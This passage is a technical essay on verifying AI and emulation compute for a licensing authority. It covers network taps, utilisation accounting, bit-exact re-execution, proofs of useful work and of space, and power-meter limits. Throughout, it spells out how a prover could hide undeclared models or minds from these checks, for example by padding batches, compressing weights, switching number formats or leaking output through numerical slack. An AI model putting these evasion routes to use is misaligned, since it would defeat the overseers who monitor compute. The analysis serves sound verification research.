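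Work other than AI needs its own verification method. For a physics simulation, the verifier could rerun the computation between two saved states. A licensing authority couldn't simply exempt such work, because a brain emulation is also a simulation that moves from one state to the next.

### What network taps record

A tap on a single AI processor would have to handle terabytes a second on proprietary links, some of which are packaged with the memory. Between servers, the rate is closer to 100 GB a second and the connections are easier to modify. A tap there that stored everything would still fill a 1 TB disk in ten seconds, so it would have to hash the data or keep only samples. Taps between servers could also record kernels, the small programs that run on an AI processor. Baker and colleagues consider how to show from such records that a cluster ran only the declared code an unsolved problem.

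A simpler option is to tap only the connection between the data centre and the outside world. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that hashes everything that crosses it. The gateway also overwrites the parts of each packet where a sender could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so their timing carries little information. Passive optical splitters give each party a copy of the signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The design still needs a working demonstration, which Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build in a few months.

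This gateway makes it hard to export the results of hidden work but doesn't directly prevent the work. That is a serious gap for a licensing authority, since a mind can run without sending anything out.

Some information could also leak out. If the verifier tolerates small numerical differences when it reruns a job, the prover has some freedom in choosing the output. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token and assume that each processor produces 2,000 tokens a second. A rack of 100 processors could then leak 20 kilobits a second, equivalent to roughly 400 English words a second. This worst case assumes the prover controls every reply, but a hidden mind could hold a conversation at a far lower rate.

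### A rack that uses 40 per cent of its arithmetic

The rack of 100 processors with 192 GB of HBM each could do 8.64 × 10^21 operations in a day if each processor did 10^15 operations a second. Suppose the verifier checks a sample of the records, finds them correct, and counts 3.46 × 10^21 operations in the declared inference, which is 40 per cent of the peak. The other 60 per cent would be enough arithmetic for 600 mouse emulations.

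But a processor rarely runs near its peak. Baker and colleagues cite utilisation from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the program. The verifier has to know why arithmetic capacity went unused before it can tell how much of it a hidden program could have used.

The processors may have been waiting for memory. Suppose each one holds its own copy of a model with 100 billion one-byte weights and can read its memory at 8 TB a second. To produce the next token, the processor has to read all 100 GB of weights, which takes 12.5 milliseconds. It can use each weight it reads for several conversations, which is called batching. Each conversation needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, or 0.2 milliseconds of arithmetic. A batch of 25 conversations therefore keeps the processor doing arithmetic for 5 of every 12.5 milliseconds, or 40 per cent of the time.

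A hidden program with its own weights would have to read them through the same busy memory. A 50 GB model that produced one token for every declared step would slow the declared work by half. The 1 GB model from the earlier examples would slow it by only 1 per cent.

Extra conversations with the declared model take even less additional time, because they use weights that the processor is reading anyway. If we ignore the time to read the conversations' own caches, the processor in this example could add 37 conversations before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. That makes 3,700 undeclared conversations on the rack, with hardly any delay to the declared ones. If the licence counts each character as a mind, most of the time the processor spends waiting for memory is usable spare capacity.

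The same 40 per cent could also come from idle periods. A rack that runs at 80 per cent by day and stands idle for twelve hours at night has the same average, but a hidden program could use the whole rack every night. The timestamps from the network taps would show the gap in the declared traffic.

A third cause is repeated calculation. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. Baker and colleagues distinguish between model utilisation, which counts each operation once, and hardware utilisation, which includes the repeats. If the software recomputes a whole forward pass, the total work rises by about a third, so a model utilisation of 40 per cent corresponds to a hardware utilisation of about 53 per cent. The extra 13 percentage points aren't spare capacity if the repeats happened, but the verifier can't confirm this from the output, which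 is the same either way. Inference normally involves much less recomputation.

### Pricing work at the fastest feasible speed

Let *u* be the share of peak arithmetic that the verified work represents, and *u*\* the highest utilisation that anyone could achieve for that work on that hardware. The work must have taken at least *u*/*u*\* of the available time, so the share that could have been free is at most

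1 − *u*/*u*\*.

This formula rearranges one of the three that Baker and colleagues give for compute accounting. The other two rely on physical measurements such as power use. For the rack, with its 2,400 processor-hours a day, the answer depends heavily on *u*\*.

| Highest feasible utilisation | Processor-hours the declared work needs | Processor-hours unaccounted for | Share of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
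| 40% | 2,400 | 0 | 0% |
| 42.1% | 2,280 | 120 | 5% |
| 50% | 1,920 | 480 | 20% |
| 60% | 1,600 | 800 | 33% |
| 90% | 1,067 | 1,333 | 56% |

The verifier can't derive *u*\* from the program the prover declares. Suppose that program keeps the rack busy for 24 hours, but the prover has secretly written another that gives the same results in 16. If the verifier reruns and times the declared program, every output will match and the measured compute will be 2,400 processor-hours, even though the faster program left the prover's rack free for eight hours.

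Batching makes *u*\* harder to determine. With 50 conversations in a batch instead of 25, the processors in the example would reach 80 per cent. Whether the operator could have formed such batches depends on when the requests arrived and how long the customers were willing to wait, and the taps can show only the arrival times.

A prover can also inflate the work itself. It might claim to have run one job several times, declare a program with unnecessary calculations and skip them, or choose a job whose output it can predict without running the whole model. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate records, inspecting the code, and requiring the prover to reproduce intermediate results. They think unnecessary calculations would be the hardest to detect, because the verifier would have to recognise that a piece of code does nothing useful.

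If the verifier assumes 60 per cent efficiency and an honest operator manages only 40, a third of the day looks suspicious although nothing was hidden. Baker and colleagues would base the assumed efficiency on what is achievable in practice and help operators reach it, perhaps with compensation, although helping them means handing technology to a rival. They expect significant error bars to remain. Some services also have good reason to run inefficiently, because smaller batches give faster replies.

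### How rounding reveals the size of a batch

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found a way to detect some of the conversations that a prover might add to a declared batch. The method relies on rounding errors, which verifiers had mostly treated as a nuisance.

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI processor splits a long sum into parts, and the software sets the split according to the shape of the matrices, which depends partly on the number of conversations in the batch. The numbers computed for one customer's reply can therefore differ in their last digits depending on how many other conversations the processor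 handled at the same time.

Many people regard these differences as random. Cankaya repeated identical runs on rented Nvidia processors, using two common programs for running language models without any special settings, and got the same result down to the last bit. Two A100s from different cloud companies agreed as well. The exceptions came from some software for integer-compressed weights, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Apart from such cases, a verifier can reproduce the output if it knows

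- the exact type of processor
- the weights, in the number format the prover used
- how the prover divided the model among processors
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at every step.

The first four rarely change. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per step.

The verifier can use a different type of processor from the machine it is checking. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary CPU and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. In a test on one block of a 4-billion-parameter model with a 4,000-token input, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real hardware.

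Suppose the prover in the example reports batches of 25 but runs 62 conversations at a time. When the verifier recomputes a reply as part of a batch of 25, the last digits will usually differ from the prover's. If the prover instead reports 62, the digits match, but the taps have recorded only 25 requests. The verifier therefore has to recompute replies and also compare the reported batch size with the declared traffic.

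The test can miss a single extra conversation. When the models generated text token by token, neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, though less often as the conversations grew longer. When the models processed prompts, identical results became more common as the prompts grew longer, and above about 4,000 tokens the batch size made no difference. The content of the other conversations never affected the result, so the rounding can show how many there were but not their content. To check the content, the verifier would need a record of the whole batch.

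Some newer software removes the effect. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses kernels that give the same result for any batch size, so an unreported conversation does not affect the output. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check.

Bit-exact checks also help detect secret faster programs, since a faster program often adds numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. They can't detect a hidden program that runs separately between the steps of the declared one, because it doesn't change the declared calculation.

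### What re-execution costs

Checking only a sample of the records takes little computation. Cankaya's example checks 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, the check has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The check takes about 3.8 × 10^18 operations, or 0.04 per cent of what the example rack could do in a day. Imitating the rounding on CPUs takes at least ten times as much computation, which by his figures would occupy about 30 server CPUs.

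This calculation treats the 3,200 conversations as independent samples, but they come from only 50 batches, and an unreported conversation affects its whole batch. If 0.1 per cent of batches contain one, checking 50 batches finds one only 5 per cent of the time, however many replies the verifier checks in each. The verifier would do better to check one reply from each of 3,200 batches. The CPU program can do this with about the same amount of computation, because it needs only the size of each batch, not the other conversations in it.

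The number of samples a verifier needs to find one mind depends on how often the mind runs. Suppose it runs as an extra conversation that is always present on one of the rack's 100 processors. It then affects 1 per cent of the steps, and 459 samples will find it with 99 per cent probability, provided it changes the rounding each time. If it runs for only a minute a day, the verifier needs about 660,000 samples for the same probability.

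*VeriLLM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that verification takes even less computation, about 1 per cent of that needed for inference. The verifier already has the complete reply, so it can process all the tokens in one pass instead of generating them one by one. The paper's formula for this share divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of prompt and reply. The result is 1 per cent only if the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. For the paper's own test, with 512 tokens in the prompt and 128 in the reply, the formula gives 80 per cent.

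The measured times are better evidence. On a 7-billion-parameter model, inference took 1,278 milliseconds and the verifier's pass took 33 milliseconds, or 2.6 per cent of the inference time. Several verifiers worked in parallel, so their total processor time may have been higher. Wang and colleagues also report an average overhead of 0.78 per cent, but don't explain how that figure relates to these times.

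The verifier's pass does roughly as much arithmetic as the inference did. It is faster mainly because it reads the weights once for the whole text, while generation reads them again for every token. The faster the check is relative to the original inference, the more arithmetic capacity that inference probably left idle.

VeriLLM also allows small numerical differences, so that work done on one type of processor can be checked on another. In Cankaya's tests, batch size affected the results less than the type of processor did, so a check that tolerates a change of processor will probably miss a few extra conversations in the batch. A verifier that requires an exact match can't process the text in one pass on an ordinary GPU, because that rounds differently from generating one token at a time.

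### Where the 95 per cent threshold comes from

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* bases its 95 per cent threshold on an argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the best ones. Generating the attempts uses much of the computing and is ordinary inference. A developer could therefore generate them covertly on declared servers and do the learning in secret data centres.

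The remaining 5 per cent matches the share of chips that the essay assumes a cheat could hide anyway. The essay bases this assumption on intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden weapons, which it says had a median error of 15 per cent, and on the expectation that chips are easier to track than weapons. When the essay appeared, its author knew of no prototype that met the threshold. A later note is more optimistic, describing recomputing outputs and proving memory use as probably workable.

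For the rack in the example, the threshold requires a very accurate estimate of *u*\*. The declared work uses 40 per cent of the peak, so the verifier would have to be sure that nobody could reach more than 42.1 per cent.

A threshold meant to slow training is also too loose to enforce a licensing rule that forbids even one unlicensed mind. The table shows how many emulated minds would fit into the remaining 5 per cent, using the earlier estimates of 1 to 2 TB for a mouse and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes for a human.

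| Declared processors | 5% of the arithmetic (operations a second) | 5% of the memory | Mouse emulations that fit | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 × 10^15 | 0.96 TB | none | doesn't fit |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^17 | 96 TB | 48 to 96 | doesn't fit |
| 200,000 | 10^19 | 1,920 TB | 960 to 1,920 | fits only on the lower estimates |

Memory sets the limit in every row. The arithmetic in the first row would be enough for 50 mouse emulations at normal speed. The verifier would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the rack's capacity to rule out even one emulation by arithmetic alone, and for 99.99998 per cent to rule out the 1 GB language model running at ten tokens a second.

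No estimate of utilisation is likely to be that precise. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, which Baker and colleagues mention when discussing how temperature affects chips. On the rack, 1 per cent of the arithmetic would be enough for ten mouse emulations. The forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every policy on AI training may have a breakdown point, a training-run size below which the policy can't be enforced. A single small mind is far below that point for compute accounting.

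Accounting for memory would be a firmer test, since a mind needs memory to hold its state, but ordinary inference leaves much of a processor's memory unaccounted for. If the 25 conversations on each processor need 5 GB for their caches, the weights and caches together take up 105 GB. The other 87 GB could hold 87 copies of the small model, unless the verifier has the prover fill that space with other data while the declared program runs.

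## Can a machine prove it is full while doing useful work?

Fill and timed challenges both prevent the owner from using the machine while they run, and occasional tests don't show what the machine does between them. Avoiding both problems would require evidence from the declared work itself, and researchers have proposed several ways to get it.

### Declared data as fill

In the last example, each processor held 100 GB of weights and 5 GB of caches and had 87 GB free. The verifier could have the prover fill the 87 GB with random data and then, while the model runs, ask for randomly chosen blocks from anywhere in the 192 GB. The weights then serve as fill too, because nothing else can occupy their space.

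The prover won't hand over blocks of secret weights, so the machine would answer with a keyed digest of each block. Cankaya suggests hashing these answers like the rest of the network traffic, so the verifier can check them later in the same way. The challenges add little load. With 4 KB blocks, the machine reads less than 4 MB in total to answer the 882 challenges needed to find a 1 GB gap.

Weights are worse fill than random data because a prover can compress them. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) models typical 8-bit weights as whole numbers from −64 to 64 with a standard deviation of 17.7. If they follow a bell curve, each carries about 6.2 bits of information but takes up 8 bits. A prover could compress 100 GB of them to about 77 GB and fit 23 copies of the 1 GB model in the freed space. Compressing weights that use the full 8-bit range would still free about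 10 GB. A deadline does little to prevent this because unpacking one block takes very little time.

Even if the verifier requires compressed weights from the start, the prover might always know a way to compress them further, because no general method can find the shortest description of a file. Encrypting the weights doesn't help either. The prover needs the key to run the model, and with the key it can store the compressed weights and encrypt a block whenever the verifier asks for one.

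Another weakness is that all 100 processors in the rack hold copies of the same model. One of them could delete part of its copy and fetch the missing blocks from a neighbour in a microsecond or two.

The caches raise a different problem, because they change while the model runs. If a block no longer matches an earlier record, the verifier has to know whether the declared program changed it. Each new token adds an entry to the cache and leaves the older ones unchanged. If the 25 conversations have 4,000 tokens each, one step adds only 0.025 per cent to the cache. The prover could commit to each entry as the model writes it, and the verifier could later recompute a sample.

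A cheating prover can also recompute entries. In a standard language model, the first layer's entry for a token depends only on that token and its position, so the prover could delete it and rebuild it almost at once. Entries in deeper layers take longer to rebuild because they depend on the rest of the text. Cankaya says it is an open problem to design a challenge protocol that handles enough kinds of data for the machine to keep working mostly as normal.

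Even a perfect version would cover only memory. The processors in the example would still have 60 per cent of their arithmetic capacity unused.

### Matrix multiplication as proof of work

The hash that a processor finds in an ordinary proof of work is of no use to anyone. When Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed such puzzles against spam in 1992, they already hoped for a version that would serve some other purpose. The useful calculation has to produce the proof itself, because if the job and the puzzle are separate, a cheat can skip the job and solve only the puzzle.

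Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein (2025), in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*, found a way to do this for the operation that dominates AI workloads. The prover chooses two matrices, *A* and *B*. A hash of these matrices and a fresh random seed determines two noise matrices, *E* and *F*. The prover multiplies the noisy matrices and then removes the effect of the noise:

*AB* = (*A* + *E*)(*B* + *F*) − *AF* − *E*(*B* + *F*).

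With single numbers *A* = 3, *B* = 2, *E* = 5 and *F* = 4, the noisy product is 8 × 6 = 48 and the corrections are 12 and 30. Subtracting the corrections gives 48 − 12 − 30 = 6, which is 3 × 2.

If the noise is fully random, the corrections take two more full multiplications. An honest prover then does three, while a cheat who doesn't need *AB* does only one. Komargodski and colleagues therefore make each noise matrix by multiplying two thin matrices, one *n* × *r* and the other *r* × *n*. Multiplying by a thin matrix takes about *n*²*r* steps instead of *n*³. For *n* = 40,000 and *r* = 128, adding and removing the noise takes six thin multiplications, which is about 2 per cent of the work of the main multiplication. For *n* = 4,096 and the same *r*, it is 19 per cent.

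But thin noise makes the product *EF* quick to compute, so a cheat could save work by filling *A* and *B* with zeros, which leaves only *EF*. The scheme prevents this by hashing the intermediate results instead of the final product. These are the running totals a computer keeps when it multiplies large matrices in blocks, adding one small product after another. Every *r*-by-*r* block of the noise looks completely random on its own, so each addition requires a real multiplication. With *n* = 40,000, there are about 30 million running totals. Komargodski and colleagues conjecture that nobody can compute them all noticeably faster than by doing the whole multiplication, even for matrices full of zeros.

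Each running total can then serve as a lottery ticket, which wins if its hash falls below a threshold. The number of wins indicates how much multiplication the prover did. Because winning is random, the verifier needs about 10,000 wins to estimate the work to within roughly 1 per cent, and a million for 0.1 per cent.

This would fix one weakness of compute accounting, which is that a prover can reuse old results and still get credit for the work. Every multiplication needs fresh noise, so a prover gets no credit for cached results. Komargodski and Weinstein (2026), in a conference version with the same title, add that a zero-knowledge proof can hide the matrices, which would protect secret weights.

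The same version defines security with an unspecified constant *C*. A prover who does a tenth of the work may have up to *C* tenths of an honest prover's chance of winning. If *C* were 2, a machine could win as often as a fully occupied one and keep half its arithmetic capacity free. Komargodski and Weinstein conjecture that no cheat gains a significant advantage, but a licensing authority would need a numerical limit on that advantage.

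Even an exact count would give only a minimum for the declared work. A hidden program can multiply its own matrices without adding noise, so its work is never counted. Even on an honest machine, the count falls well short of capacity, because only matrix multiplication produces tickets. Komargodski and colleagues estimate that matrix multiplication makes up at least half of the computation in typical training, and often 70 to 80 per cent.

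Text generation fits the scheme badly because it multiplies the weights by a narrow matrix. With 25 conversations in a batch and *r* = 128, creating the noise for the weights would take about five times as much arithmetic as the multiplication it protects. Even with *r* = 16, it would add at least 64 per cent to the arithmetic. Training and processing long prompts use wider matrices, so they suit the scheme better.

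### What Pearl's miners compute

The scheme already runs on a large scale in Pearl, a blockchain whose miners earn coins for winning tickets. Together AI, an AI infrastructure company, endorsed it on the grounds that processors could earn coins while doing AI work, at no extra cost. Basu's measurements from May and June 2026 suggest that the miners do no AI work. The most widely used mining program appears to fill its matrices with random numbers, which the protocol allows. A mining pool also accepted 44 results from Basu's own program, which filled its matrices with random numbers too.

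Basu estimates that the network has the computing power of 320,000 consumer GPUs, none of it doing useful work. The evidence for the whole network is indirect. Basu examined one pool with about 21 per cent of the computing power and searched the mining program for words associated with AI software, which a programmer could have removed. Still, miners have a good reason to leave out the AI work. Basu estimates that inference would slow their mining by 10 to 30 per cent, and many only just break even.

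A licensing authority doesn't need the work to be useful, but it does need to know which model the machine was running. An unlicensed model's matrices would win as many tickets as a licensed model's. Checking whether the numbers look like real weights isn't enough, because Basu found that random numbers drawn from a bell curve can pass a simple statistical test. The prover would have to show that the matrices came from the declared weights and inputs.

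Pearl also shows how little memory such work needs. During mining, the processors were 95 to 100 per cent busy but used only 2.7 to 3.7 GB of their memory. One of them, an AMD MI300X, has 192 GB, so about 188 GB stayed free.

### Useful data inside the fill

Proofs of space normally fill a disk with data that has no other use. *Proofs of Catalytic Space* (Pietrzak, 2018) describes a scheme in which the same space can also hold a backup. The prover generates the same labels as in an ordinary proof of space, each a hash of earlier labels, and XORs each one with a block of useful data. If the label is 1011 and the data is 0110, the prover stores 1101. To recover the data, the prover regenerates the label and applies XOR again.

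The prover must commit to the data before it generates the labels, and every hash must depend on that commitment. Otherwise the prover could store only zeros and claim afterwards that its data happened to equal the labels.

Pietrzak wants the embedded data to be slow to recover, a property he calls locking. If the prover could read any block quickly, it could use that data as the fill for a second proof and claim the same space twice. At 100 million sequential hashes a second, recovering a block from a proof with 4.3 billion labels should take at least about 43 seconds. A licensed model stored this way would be too slow to read to serve customers, so the method suits archives on a server's disks much better than data in HBM.

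Pietrzak also improved the guarantee for the underlying proof of space. The original security proof covered only cheats who store some of the labels and discard the rest. His covers cheats who store any kind of data, and it can guarantee a share of the space as close to 100 per cent as desired. A cheat who stores less than that share needs about as long to answer as one who regenerates all the labels, even with massive parallelism. The constants in his proof are too weak for practical sizes, but he reports that Ben Fisch later obtained practical constants with a different construction.

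A variant lets the owner update the data, but the file is about 10 per cent larger than the data it holds. To change a block quickly, the owner must know its current contents, so Pietrzak envisages a working copy stored elsewhere. On a processor with 87 GB of spare memory, the fill could hold a backup of about 79 GB of the weights. This backup would be of little use, because HBM loses its contents when the power goes off.

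Embedded data creates a new risk for a licensing authority, because the owner chooses what goes into the fill and could include the saved state of an unlicensed mind. The mind couldn't run while locked, but the owner could recover it after the last test. The authority would therefore have to check the embedded data as well as the space.

Proofs of replication use a similar construction to show that a prover stores several separate copies of the same file. Each copy uses different labels, so one copy can't stand in for another. This would deal with the 100 identical models in the rack. The goals of the two kinds of proof conflict, however, because a storage customer wants to read a file quickly and a proof of catalytic space has to make reading slow. Pietrzak's catalytic scheme also doesn't force a prover to store separate copies. The prover can keep one plain copy of the file and combine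 it with different labels when asked.

Even fast recovery would be too slow for a running model. Reading 100 GB of encoded weights in 32-byte blocks takes at least 3.1 billion hashes. At a billion hashes a second, each step would take more than three seconds instead of 12.5 milliseconds.

Filecoin, a network that rents out disk space, proposed proofs of replication to reward the storage of real files. Basu estimates that only 36 per cent of its space is in use, although the quantities behind this figure appear to contain a unit error. Owners don't necessarily put useful data in the space just because a protocol lets them.

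### Memory exhaustion protocols

A memory exhaustion protocol is meant to keep the entire memory provably full while an arbitrary declared program runs. So far it exists only as an informal sketch from December 2025. Its author thinks the sketch is fairly likely to contain major errors and says its analysis of arbitrary programs may be false.

In the sketch, the prover runs the declared program, modified to depend on random numbers from the verifier. At the end, the verifier accepts or reports a violation. A violation is hard to define precisely. A rule against computing anything except the declared result would be too strict, because a language model computes the results of its middle layers on the way to an answer. The author has not found a better definition.

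The simplest case is a machine that is supposed to compute nothing. Filling its memory with random data, as in a proof of erasure, limits the prover to what catalytic computing allows. Another version needs less data transfer because the prover generates the fill itself. The verifier then asks a rapid series of questions, and each answer combines stored data with new numbers from the verifier. Answering on time takes all of an honest prover's time, and is impossible for a prover who has deleted too much of the fill.

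On a real server, the prover might have the CPU answer the questions while the GPU does other work. The author suggests using matrix multiplication for the questions, since GPUs are much better at it than CPUs, but hasn't checked whether the method would work on an H100.

With encrypted weights, the problem is that the prover holds the key. To cover a program that does useful work, the sketch hides the key using program obfuscation, which turns a program into another that gives the same outputs but hides how it works, even from someone who has a copy. In outline, the obfuscated program contains the key and uses it to unscramble the data it needs, carries out one step of the declared program and scrambles the result. The prover can run the program but can't extract the key, so the memory looks like random data to the prover throughout.

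The strongest form of obfuscation would reveal nothing about a program beyond what a person could learn by trying inputs and looking at the outputs. Cryptographers have proved that no method can achieve this for every program. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can tell which one was obfuscated. The author thinks this weaker form would probably be enough.

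Known methods for the weaker form are far too slow for a language model, because they replace each elementary operation with long calculations on encrypted values. If obfuscation made a program a million times slower, the 12.5-millisecond step would take about three and a half hours. The author hopes that a method limited to matrix multiplication and the simple functions between layers might be faster.

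The author also doubts that anyone needs such a protocol. Two rival states could put their processors in a data centre in Greenland and have technicians from both sides set up each one together. A licensing authority could install the declared program itself, but would have to trust that the hardware runs nothing else.

### Combining the methods

None of these methods covers both memory and arithmetic at a cost that an AI company would accept.

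| Method | Memory covered | Arithmetic covered | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data as fill | Everything except what compression or recomputation can free | None | Very little time, but the owner can't use the filled space |
| Proofs of useful work | Very little | Large matrix multiplications, if the conjecture holds | About 2% for very large matrices, 19% for medium ones, over 60% for text generation |
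| Proofs of catalytic space | Nearly all of the reserved space | None | Slow access to the data, and about 10% more space if the data must be updatable |
| Memory exhaustion protocols | Nearly all, in theory | Nearly all for an idle machine, unclear for a working one | Prohibitive for a working machine |

For training, the verifier could combine the first two methods. The weights and some random fill would occupy the memory, while the noisy multiplications would provide evidence that the arithmetic was done. If the declared work left part of the processor idle, low-priority puzzles could use the rest. The prover would then have to support its claim about the declared program's share of the processor with winning tickets, though the owner would have to pay for the puzzles' electricity.

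## How can the verifier check true capacity and total work?

Every limit on hidden work depends on a figure for the machine's capacity, which usually comes from the owner or the manufacturer. If that figure is too low, every method described so far fails to detect the extra capacity. In a timed challenge, a processor with undeclared arithmetic units finishes early and can spend the remaining time on something else. In compute accounting, the declared work seems to fill the whole day, even though the machine could have done more.

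### Hardware that the specification leaves out

Many processors contain more hardware than their owners can use. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's H100* describes a die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits) with 144 multiprocessors and 12 memory controllers. Nvidia sells one version with 132 multiprocessors switched on, and another that has 114 multiprocessors and 10 memory controllers switched on. The A100's die has 128 multiprocessors, but the product uses 108. Cankaya explains that manufacturers routinely switch off defective units so that every chip of a given product has the same number of active ones.

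Some of the unused units may work, because not every die has as many faults as the product allows for. An ordinary buyer gets the advertised number of active units, but a state that controls the factory might have some chips made with more. If each of the 100 processors in the example rack had all 144 multiprocessors active and the verifier counted only 132, the rack would have 9 per cent more arithmetic capacity than declared, enough for about 90 mouse emulations. Memory could also exceed the declared amount. An H100 with 80 GB has 8 GB for each of its ten active controllers, so two more controllers with memory attached would add 16 GB.

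The spare flash in solid-state disks is also hidden capacity. If a disk sold as 1 TB contains 1,024 GiB of flash, the computer cannot address about 100 GB of it. A server tray with 15 TB of such disks has 1.5 TB of spare flash, about enough to store a mouse emulation but not to run one.

A faster clock adds capacity without extra parts. Running the rack 5 per cent faster than declared would provide enough arithmetic for another 50 mouse emulations. Raising the clock speed usually requires a higher voltage, which makes each operation use more energy, so a power meter might reveal it.

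### Number formats as extra capacity

A processor's peak arithmetic rate depends on how it stores numbers. The A100 can do 19.5 trillion operations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit whole numbers. Smaller numbers need less circuitry, so the processor can handle more of them at once. Tirumala and Wong (2024) list the rates for Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors, which double from 16 bits to 8 and again from 8 to 4. The rate also doubles if the program sets half the values to zero in a regular pattern that lets the hardware skip them.

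Suppose the prover declares 16-bit work that needs half of a processor's time. In the other half, the processor could do as many 8-bit operations as it could do 16-bit operations in the full time, or twice as many 4-bit operations if it is a Blackwell. Language models often run well in these smaller formats. The verifier should therefore calculate how much processor time the declared work needs at the peak rate for its format, and assume that hidden work uses the fastest format available.

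The fastest number format differs from chip to chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, Blackwell Ultra does 15 quadrillion 4-bit floating-point operations a second but only 0.3 quadrillion operations on 8-bit whole numbers. A verifier that measured its capacity in 8-bit whole-number operations, as it might for the A100, would underestimate it by a factor of 50.

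The verifier also needs to check the declared number format, because a prover who declares 16-bit work and does it in 8 bits may finish in half the time. The format can change in the middle of a calculation on the H100, which Nvidia describes as having a component that selects 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic for each layer of a language model. Recomputing the results exactly would expose an undeclared change of format, because the rounding would differ.

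### What inspectors can establish

An inspector who takes a processor apart can check its memory more easily than its multiprocessors. Each stack of HBM is a separate component that the inspector can count and test. Multiprocessors are regions of a single die, and the inspector may see 144 of them without being able to tell how many are active. The safe assumption is that all of them are. But if only 132 are active, an honest owner who keeps all 132 busy will still appear to have 8 per cent of the chip to spare.

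A benchmark measures what a processor does in practice, which is only a lower limit on its capacity. A chip that completes 10^15 operations in a second can do at least that many, but it might be able to do more if the owner slowed it down for the test. The verifier can prevent such slowdowns by benchmarking chips that it controls, preferably ones it has picked at random from the prover's deliveries. The result applies to the chips in the data centre only if they are of the same kind.

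Taking a processor apart usually destroys it, so the verifier has to inspect a sample. If the prover has altered 5 per cent of 10,000 processors, dismantling 90 at random gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one altered processor. If the prover has altered only one processor in a rack of 100, the verifier has to dismantle 99 for the same chance of finding it.

These checks also assume that nobody swaps or modifies the chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart propose counting the chips by unique identifiers and inspecting them for tampering, which they expect to be easy only if the chips have good tamper-evident features. Baker and colleagues add security cameras, checks on the chips' chain of custody, and construction checks for hidden rooms that could house undeclared computers. Suppliers' records could reveal other specialised equipment that a declared data centre doesn't account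 for.

### Why a power meter leaves so much open

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable provides an independent check on the total amount of work. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data centre's expected power draw with its actual draw to find undeclared chips. It is harder to determine how much hidden work could run on declared chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a limit on that work and measures the inputs to the limit on Nvidia A100s.

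A processor's power draw equals its rate of operations times the energy per operation, plus an overhead for leakage, cooling and idle circuits. A power meter measures only the total, so it can't distinguish a processor doing many low-energy operations from one doing a few high-energy operations if both draw the same power.

The analysis assumes that the prover can't falsify the meter's readings, and that these differ from the true power draw only by random noise that averages out over time. Kimpson and colleagues set this noise to zero. The analysis also assumes that the declared work really ran. A power meter can't establish this, so the verifier needs one of the methods for checking declared work, such as re-execution. The main result also requires the verifier to have confirmed the declared number format. The prover can choose everything else, including the clock speed, the data being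 multiplied and the format of any hidden work.

The first experiment measured how much the energy per operation can vary. One A100 multiplied matrices in five number formats, with six kinds of data, stored either close to the processor's cores or farther away. The lowest-energy combination used 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the highest used 19.5. The format made by far the largest difference, a factor of 13.5, while the location of the data changed the energy by only 4 per cent.

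The energy used per operation varied with the data by a factor of almost two, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules for 16-bit numbers. A circuit uses energy mainly when its bits switch between 0 and 1. Multiplying zeros causes little switching, while data in which every bit flips from one number to the next causes a lot.

In the second experiment, which measured the overhead, the processor drew 62.9 watts when cold and unused and 96.2 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for 5 per cent meter error widens this range to 41.2 watts. In the third experiment, Kimpson and colleagues added increasing amounts of hidden work to a fixed ten-second window that already contained declared work. Each hidden 8-bit operation added at least 0.51 picojoules at 95 per cent confidence. The hidden operations multiplied zeros, so this is close to the least energy a cheat could use per operation.

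### How the limit comes to 1.16

Suppose the declared 16-bit work takes 42 per cent of the A100's peak rate, or 131 trillion operations a second. This work draws 287 watts on top of the overhead if the data takes a lot of energy to process, but only 144 if it takes little. A prover who uses low-energy data can therefore use 143 watts for hidden work while the total power draw stays at a level an honest machine could reach. Keeping the overhead at the bottom of its range frees another 41 watts. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, these 184 watts are enough for 361 trillion hidden operations a second, which is 1.16 times the processor's peak rate in the declared format.

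The hidden work also has to fit on the processor. The declared work leaves 58 per cent of the processor's time free. At 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, that is enough for hidden work averaging 362 trillion operations a second, which is almost the same as the limit set by energy.

In general, if the declared work uses a share *h* of the peak rate, the hidden work can't exceed the smaller of two amounts:

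*β*(*h*) = min [ *h*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*r*_hidden + Δ*P*/(*r*_hidden *F*), *γ*(1 − *h*) ].

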